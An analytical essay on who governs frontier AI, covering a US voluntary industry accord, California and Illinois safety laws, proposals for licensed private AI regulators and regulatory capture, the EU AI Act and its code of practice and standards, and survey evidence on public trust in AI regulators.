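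Clayton said on 17 October that Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk (2026). By November the tone had softened, and an official told Bloomberg that the Force had asked agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months so that more companies would report them.

This could be a good idea. American pilots who report an honest mistake to a confidential safety programme can usually avoid a penalty, and airlines have learned a lot from those reports. But that protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records, the hospital should still be able to sue. Officials can decline to punish a company on the government's behalf, but they have much less right to waive the rights of the company's victims.

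On 3 December the Force met the six signatories and agreed on dates with them. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then too. These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, though the company still wouldn't face a penalty.

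Clayton has pointed to finance as a model, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission worked with the industry to find ways of managing risk. But financial agencies can punish banks, and the Force has no such powers of its own. Neither does METR, which Anthropic has compared to a bank examiner. The FTC and the Pentagon have such powers over some of what AI companies do, and the Force may not need its own if Congress acts on its report. The Democrats will control both houses from January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that they were already planning investigations but hadn't settled which committees would handle AI.

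### What the states require

California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier models, exactly a year before the Accord. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report the most serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Some of the same companies therefore already had to report to California while the Force was still considering mandatory reports.

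Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires outside safety audits. The Accord calls for much the same thing, but Illinois's elected legislators voted for SB 315, and a company can't withdraw from it.

A state legislature still answers only to its own voters. People in Ohio face the same risks from the same models as people in Illinois, but had no say in SB 315. Companies also complain, with some justification, that they may have to satisfy fifty legislatures. Congress could address both complaints by replacing the state laws with one national law, and in the autumn of 2026 it was considering a bill called the FRONTIER Act.

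In January 2026 the Trump administration's Justice Department set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. A new departmental task force has taken over that work and is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). The department may ask a judge whether a state has exceeded its powers, but a voluntary accord can't override a state law. If the department won its cases and Congress did nothing, companies would have only a voluntary promise in place of their legal obligations under those state laws.

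### Private regulators with a public licence

California has also tried to regulate AI auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic backed two measures there, SB 813 and AB 1405. Crowell & Moring describe the state's new laws as creating a process for validating AI auditors. AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it, required auditors to register with the state and gave people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

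SB 813 was more ambitious in its original 2025 form. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI, sponsored the bill. The attorney general would have licensed private organisations to set safety standards and certify the developers that met them, and could have revoked the licence of an organisation that lost its independence. A certified developer would have gained a defence in court if somebody sued it for an injury its model had caused.

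In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark propose a market for private AI regulators. The proposal builds on Hadfield's earlier work about law in general. A government would first set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents. It would then license several private regulators and require every AI company to buy the services of one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the target, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

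Governments struggle to pay what AI engineers earn, and a law can be out of date by the time it takes effect. A private regulator could address both problems by hiring the engineers and updating its tests every month. The elected government would still choose the goal, so private regulation seems to keep the moral question separate from the technical one.

Companies may hire the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bad ones. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch a lenient regulator by looking at its results. This works well for technologies such as self-driving cars, which have enough crashes to count, but badly for rare disasters, because there are too few of them to judge a regulator by.

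Suppose a strict regulator holds each client's risk of causing a disaster to 1 in 1,000 a year, while a lax one allows 1 in 100. Each has ten clients for five years, which makes 50 company-years. The chance of a clean record is then:

- Strict regulator: 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%.
- Lax regulator: 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

The lax regulator is ten times as dangerous as the other, but more often than not it would finish five years with a perfect record and happier customers. To tell the two apart, the government would have to inspect their methods, which requires some of the expertise it was hoping to buy. Licensed regulators might therefore reduce the number of experts a government needs, but it would still need some.

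### What would show capture

Clark worked at OpenAI when the paper came out, and Hadfield advised the company. Clark later co-founded Anthropic and led its policy work for years. Two companies that private regulators would oversee have thus backed a scheme partly designed by people who worked for them, which naturally raises the suspicion of regulatory capture.

A company may back a rule because the rule will hurt its smaller rivals or head off a stricter one, but it may also simply agree with the rule, so industry support doesn't prove self-dealing. Seat belts were still a good idea after car makers came to support them. Hadfield had also been arguing for competing private regulators before Anthropic existed, and for fields unrelated to AI, which doesn't fit a simple story of self-dealing.

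Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a more demanding test. Someone who alleges capture should say what policy would serve the public and show that the actual policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry sought that change and that its efforts plausibly caused it.

In SB 813, the provision to examine for capture is the defence in court for companies with certified models. The defence is worth money to a company because it helps defeat injured people's claims, but the public gains only if certified models are safer. If successive drafts and lobbyists' letters showed that companies asked for this protection and got it, while safety requirements they disliked were dropped, that would be good evidence of capture. Evidence that companies accepted costly duties they had first opposed would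 count against it.

Once auditors were at work, more evidence would come from how often they fail a client, whether a client that fails can switch to a more lenient auditor, and how many auditors later take jobs with the companies they assessed. If an auditor has failed no one after a few years, someone should check its work, although its clients might be very good. It also matters who bears the costs. A rule that raised expenses mainly for start-ups would look like protection for the leading companies, but SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

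The Accord is different. An executive drafted it for his own industry, but there was no regulator to capture, so it is self-regulation signed by a president. The Force's request to limit liability is closer to capture in the usual sense, because public officials went from threatening companies to protecting them within about a month. Even so, officials might have concluded on their own that threats were discouraging reports. It would help to know who suggested the change and whether more reports followed.

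### From the European Parliament to the AI Office

The European Union has a general law on AI that elected politicians voted for, while the United States has no such law at the federal level. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The Council, where ministers from the member states vote, approved it two months later.

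The EU's AI Act covers AI in many settings and has a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers make. All developers of these models must document how the models work. Those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, test the models and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

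Parliament and the Council left enforcement of this chapter to the Commission, which does the work through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to:

- demand documents from a developer;
- test a model itself or appoint experts to do so;
- order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

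A developer with €50 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of €1.5 billion, which it could challenge in the EU's courts. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

For the year in which the duties applied but the fines didn't, the Commission promised to be patient with companies that had signed its code of practice and were following it in good faith. The move to formal enforcement is hard for outsiders to follow because the Commission can ask a company for documents without announcing it. The number of fines is therefore a poor measure of how much pressure the Commission is applying, and neither voters nor the company's rivals can see most of what the two sides discuss.

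This step largely preserves the democratic mandate. Nobody votes for the officials in the AI Office, but elected politicians gave them a defined task, and Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission. The Commission may also change the 10²⁵ threshold as technology improves, but Parliament or the Council normally has three months to block the change, and either can revoke the power altogether. This is a reasonable way to keep the threshold up to date, although a busy legislature may let a change through without noticing it.

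### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but specifies little about how. The details are in a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to chair the drafting. They included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and one of the founders of modern AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About a thousand people and organisations took part, including academics, publishers, campaigners and AI companies.

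The companies that make the models had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that everybody else had far fewer chances to be heard. The chairs had a good reason to talk to the developers separately, because nobody else knew which tests were practical. But a privacy campaigner might also know something the chairs didn't, and the companies have an interest in presenting the cheaper option as the only practical one.

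The harder problem is that the third draft of the code narrowed the law's meaning. Parliament and the Council had defined systemic risk broadly, to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The chairs moved several of these harms to a list that companies could choose to consider. In March 2025, Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission, calling this dangerous and undemocratic.

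The final code is a compromise. Companies must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide which of those count.

The chairs may have been right that nobody can yet measure a model's effect on democracy as well as its skill at hacking. But deciding that a harm is too vague to assess affects how much the law protects people from it, and the thirteen experts had no special authority to make that choice about priorities. The legislators noticed and got part of the decision reversed, which is roughly how correction should work, although they had to write an angry letter to do it.

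Companies don't have to sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Because signing is voluntary, the code is more acceptable than a binding law with the same authors would be. Meta's refusal is mild evidence against the view that the industry got the code it wanted.

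The code lets each signatory write its own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable and then explain them to the AI Office. The authority to decide how much danger Europeans should live with has thus passed from Parliament to the Commission, then to the chairs, and finally to the companies. The AI Office can object to a company's criteria, but Parliament hasn't given it a numerical limit on which to base an objection.

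### Standards that private bodies write

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn these rules into technical standards. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to their committees. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

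This arrangement has worked well for lifts and toys, where engineers mostly have to settle questions such as how strong a cable should be. But an AI standard may have to define how much more often a program can wrongly reject women than men. Statisticians can list measures of fairness and prove that some of them can't all hold at once, but they can't prove which one a rejected applicant is owed.

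Corporate Europe Observatory found that in early 2025 more than half the members of the main AI committee came from companies or consultancies, and about a tenth came from civil society. This imbalance could arise without anyone planning it. Committee work takes years, and companies pay their engineers to do it, but a charity for disabled jobseekers usually can't pay its staff to take part. The people a weak standard would probably harm most are therefore the least likely to help write it.

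EU law limits such delegation. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that European institutions can't give private bodies wide discretion over policy. Officially, CEN and CENELEC have no such discretion, because their standards are voluntary and the Commission checks them. In practice, most companies will follow a standard if doing so means they are presumed to comply with the law. The Commission also asked for outside help because it lacked the expertise to write the standards itself, so it may find checking them almost as hard.

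For a long time people had to pay to read European standards. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in free access to standards that form part of EU law. Member states and Parliament can also formally object to a standard. These safeguards are useful, but they mainly help people who already know that a standard on data quality might affect whether they get a job.

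The committees have also affected when the law applies. They missed their original 2025 deadline, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready. Parliament and the Council had to approve the delay, so the final decision was democratic, but the committees, which are private bodies, had already left lawmakers without a convenient alternative.

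### Keeping the decision and delegating the work

A legislature can't competently write every test for a language model, but it can delegate the technical work and still keep control of the decisions. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, but the Commission decides how to respond. If the standards bodies fail, the Commission can write common specifications itself. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire people who can test the most capable models. The institute has no power to regulate, so its staff supply evidence to ministers, who make the decisions.

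This costs money and takes time. Public agencies will lose some of their best people to the companies, and even good staff will need information that only the companies have. Agencies should get it by asking companies for evidence and publishing the answers. A developer can explain that a test would take six months without also deciding whether Europeans should wait that long for the model.

Legislators also have to do more to define "acceptable" risk. The term appears in laws because people who disagree about what it means can still vote for it. If a legislature doesn't define it, an auditor, a standards committee or a company will. The European Parliament could require companies to publish their criteria for acceptable risk, and could vote on the loosest criteria that the Commission may approve. Congress could do the same for the auditors that the six signatories are about to hire. Congress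 used to have an Office of Technology Assessment, whose experts explained such choices to members of both parties and left the decisions to them, but it stopped funding the office in 1995.

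## Whom the public trusts to govern AI

Legislatures could take back more decisions about AI from committees and companies, but many voters doubt that legislators would handle them well. Polls can measure this doubt. They are evidence only of perceived legitimacy, but they help predict whether people will accept and obey a regulator's rules.

### More rules from a government they distrust

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each. In the second, from June and July 2026, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% said it had done too much. The first, from February and March, had almost the same result. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan research organisation, asked a larger sample how much they trusted the government and companies with AI.

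| Survey | What it asked Americans | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026, 1,330 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% |
| The same survey | Should the federal government or state governments take the lead? | Federal 52%, state 15%, not sure 33% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026, 5,119 adults | How much confidence do you have in the US government to regulate AI effectively? | At least some 25%, little or none 67% |
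| The same survey | How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | At least some 33%, little or none 59% |

Two surveys found that 65% of Americans thought the government had regulated AI too little, while 25% had at least some confidence that it could regulate AI effectively and 67% did not. If both surveys describe the country accurately, at least 32% of Americans want more regulation from a government they don't trust to regulate (65 + 67 − 100).

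Saying that the government has done too little is partly a complaint about the government, so many people who say this probably lack confidence in it. They can still want it to do more, just as someone who thinks the town's fire brigade is hopeless may well want it to have more engines.

Support for regulating AI seems to be almost unrelated to trust in government. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7, and how much confidence they had in their own government. Agreement averaged 5.3 overall and above the neutral 4 in every country. The correlation between the two answers was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

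People also seem surer about wanting rules than about who should make them. In Annenberg's first survey, only 1% were unsure whether the government had done enough, but a third didn't know whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Some of that difference may come from the answer choices, since people undecided about the government's efforts could choose "about the right amount." But the share who didn't know who should lead was higher, at 42%, among those who hadn't used AI in the past month.

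### Trust in other countries' regulators

*Public Opinion*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), cites a survey in which 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the highest was 81%, in Singapore.

Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 55% of adults had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 32% didn't. The share who had such trust was 89% in India and 22% in Greece.

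People also judged regulators in other places. The median shares who trusted each to regulate AI effectively, according to the Pew Research Center, were:

- the European Union: 53%;
- the United States: 37%;
- China: 27%.

If the United States and China agreed on rules between themselves, they would probably cause a lot of resentment elsewhere, even if the rules were good. People trust the EU more, although that may simply be because it is easier to trust a regulator that governs few of the leading companies.

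### The president, the wording and the sponsor

Trust in a regulator depends a good deal on who is president. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats, according to Pew's survey report *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Because these shifts partly offset each other, the overall share rose only from 62% to 67%.

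Democrats may have had reasons besides party loyalty, since the Trump administration had just set up a team to challenge state AI laws. But Republicans also became more confident in the government while it was regulating less, probably partly because their own party was in power.

Democrats and Republicans differ less on the need for rules. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

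The wording of a question can matter as much as the respondent's party. IT-Online, a South African technology site, reports that in Pew's 2025 study 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Less than a year later, 61% of Republicans told Pew they had little or no confidence in the US government to do so, which leaves at most 39% who had some. The difference probably comes from the wording, since Republicans can hardly have lost that much faith in Trump so quickly. The first question was about trusting one's country and the second was about confidence in its government, which patriotic people can easily distinguish. If so, the median of 55% across 25 countries may overstate how much people trust their governments.

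Survey questions about companies vary even more. When Pew asked about confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 33% had at least some. When Anthropic asked who should make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to do so. The second question is closer to who should govern AI, because a company might use its own product carefully without being fit to decide what everyone else may build. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked Americans whom they trusted to use AI responsibly, and subtracted the share who distrusted each organisation from the share who trusted it. AI companies scored −14, and the federal government scored lower. This doesn't show that the public would rather have companies than government regulate AI, because the question was only about using it.

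Anthropic's survey calls for some caution because the company paid for it. According to tokenfeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else*, it covered 51,993 people in November and December 2025. A sample that large makes random error tiny, but the choice of questions can still bias the result. The result looks unflattering to Anthropic, which is some reason to believe it. But Anthropic has long argued for regulation, and a finding that people "want accountability from the companies building it" supports that argument. Pew, which has no product to sell, also found that most Americans lack confidence in the companies, so the direction of the result is probably right.

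Gallup surveyed Americans in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to win the technological competition with China. Majorities favoured government regulation, shared rules among companies, testing by independent experts, and work with other countries. Respondents could favour all of these at once, so the results are little evidence of whom they would choose if the regulators disagreed.

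Few polls ask whether scientists should be in charge of governing AI. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans conducted before ChatGPT was released. Respondents thought all 13 problems on the list were important for governments and technology companies to manage, but they had only low to moderate trust in any of the governments, companies and other bodies that might manage AI.

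### Choosing between two proposals

Asking people whom they trust doesn't reveal how much it matters to them. They might distrust companies but not care much whether a company or a ministry writes a rule, as long as the rule protects them. Lundgren and Tallberg tested this with a conjoint experiment, a method that asks people to choose between packages and works out which parts of the packages swayed them. It went like this:

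1. Each person read a short, balanced introduction to AI in the workplace, in policing or in war.
2. They saw two imaginary proposals for regulating it. A computer had randomly given each proposal an aim (people's safety or technological innovation), an author (government authorities or technology firms) and a level (national or international).
3. They chose the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7.
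4. They did this three times for each of the three subjects, so everybody made nine choices.

The proposals were randomly attributed to governments or firms, so the two groups had the same aims and levels on average. If people still chose the government proposals more often, the reason must have been who proposed them.

Most people seem to care who writes the rules, but they care much more about what the rules are for. Changing a proposal's author from technology firms to government raised its chance of being chosen by 2.9 percentage points, and making it international rather than national also raised it by 2.9 points. Changing its aim from innovation to safety raised it by 12.5 points. Added together, these effects imply that a national safety rule written by technology firms would be chosen about 53% of the time, and an international innovation rule written by governments about 47%.

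The average also hides large differences between countries:

| Country | Effect of a government author instead of firms | Effect of international instead of national rules |
|---|---|---|
| China | +10.5 points | −4.0 |
| Germany | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United Kingdom | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +2.8 | No clear effect |
| India | No clear effect | +5.4 |
| South Africa | No clear effect | +7.0 |
| Brazil | −2.6 | +4.6 |

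People's preferences for who should write the rules also depended on the subject. They preferred government for policing and war, but had no clear preference for the workplace. Support for international rules was strongest for war, where one country's choices most obviously endanger another.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current regulation is "systematically misaligned" with what citizens want, especially in the United States, where the government leaves much to companies. They are right about the direction of the mismatch, but the ratings suggest it is fairly mild. Proposals written by government rated only 0.07 points higher on the seven-point scale. Even the least popular package, a national innovation rule written by firms, averaged about 4.5, slightly above neutral.

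The 2.9-point preference for government may also be less settled than it appears. It was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third subjects people considered than in the first, which implies it was close to zero when they began. Perhaps they worked out what they thought as they went along, or got tired and started using a simple rule. The preference for safety didn't change in this way.

The survey also included an easy three-question quiz, which asked, for example, which of Anthropic, Maersk, Rio Tinto and Allianz was known for developing AI. Only 23% of people got all three questions right, and they favoured government over firms more strongly than the rest did. So did people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs, who also cared less about safety than people with none of these. The officials and engineers who sit on standards committees mostly belong to this group, so they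 can't assume that other people would strike the same balance between safety and innovation.

### The same decision from a different authority

A conjoint experiment measures which proposal people would like, not whether they would accept a decision they disliked, which is the harder test of a regulator. To measure acceptance, researchers would have to give everyone the same decision about AI, tell some people that a company had made it and others that a parliament or a panel of citizens had, and compare how many in each group accepted it. Few studies of AI governance have done this. Lee and colleagues' experiment with an algorithm that divided goods comes fairly close, but it concerned small groups, not a government regulating an industry.

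Peter Esaiasson, a political scientist in Gothenburg, and his colleagues ran a large number of experiments on other political decisions, varying both how a decision was made and whether people got what they wanted. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), they report that a fair procedure helped people accept a decision, but getting the outcome they preferred mattered far more. This fits the AI experiment, in which the aim of a rule mattered about four times as much as who made it. If a government takes a decision away from companies, people who dislike the outcome probably won't be much happier about it.

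Such evidence is useful to anyone designing a regulator. If most people in a country would resist rules from technology firms, the government will have to spend more on enforcement or have someone else write the rules. But the evidence can't establish who has the right to make them. Brazilians' slight preference for rules written by technology firms doesn't entitle Google to regulate Brazil. In China, people strongly preferred the government, but they can't vote it out, and some may not have felt free to criticise it in a survey.

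In survey experiments collected in *Legitimacy Politics* (2023), Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg told people that governments, campaign groups or the institutions themselves had praised or criticised bodies such as the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund. Criticism generally lowered people's opinion of an institution more than praise raised it, and governments and campaign groups were more persuasive than the institutions themselves. The messages didn't change the institutions or whatever right they had to make rules, so public belief in that right can easily change when the right itself has not. An international agency for AI could therefore lose much of its public support because a few governments attacked it, even if it had done nothing to deserve it.
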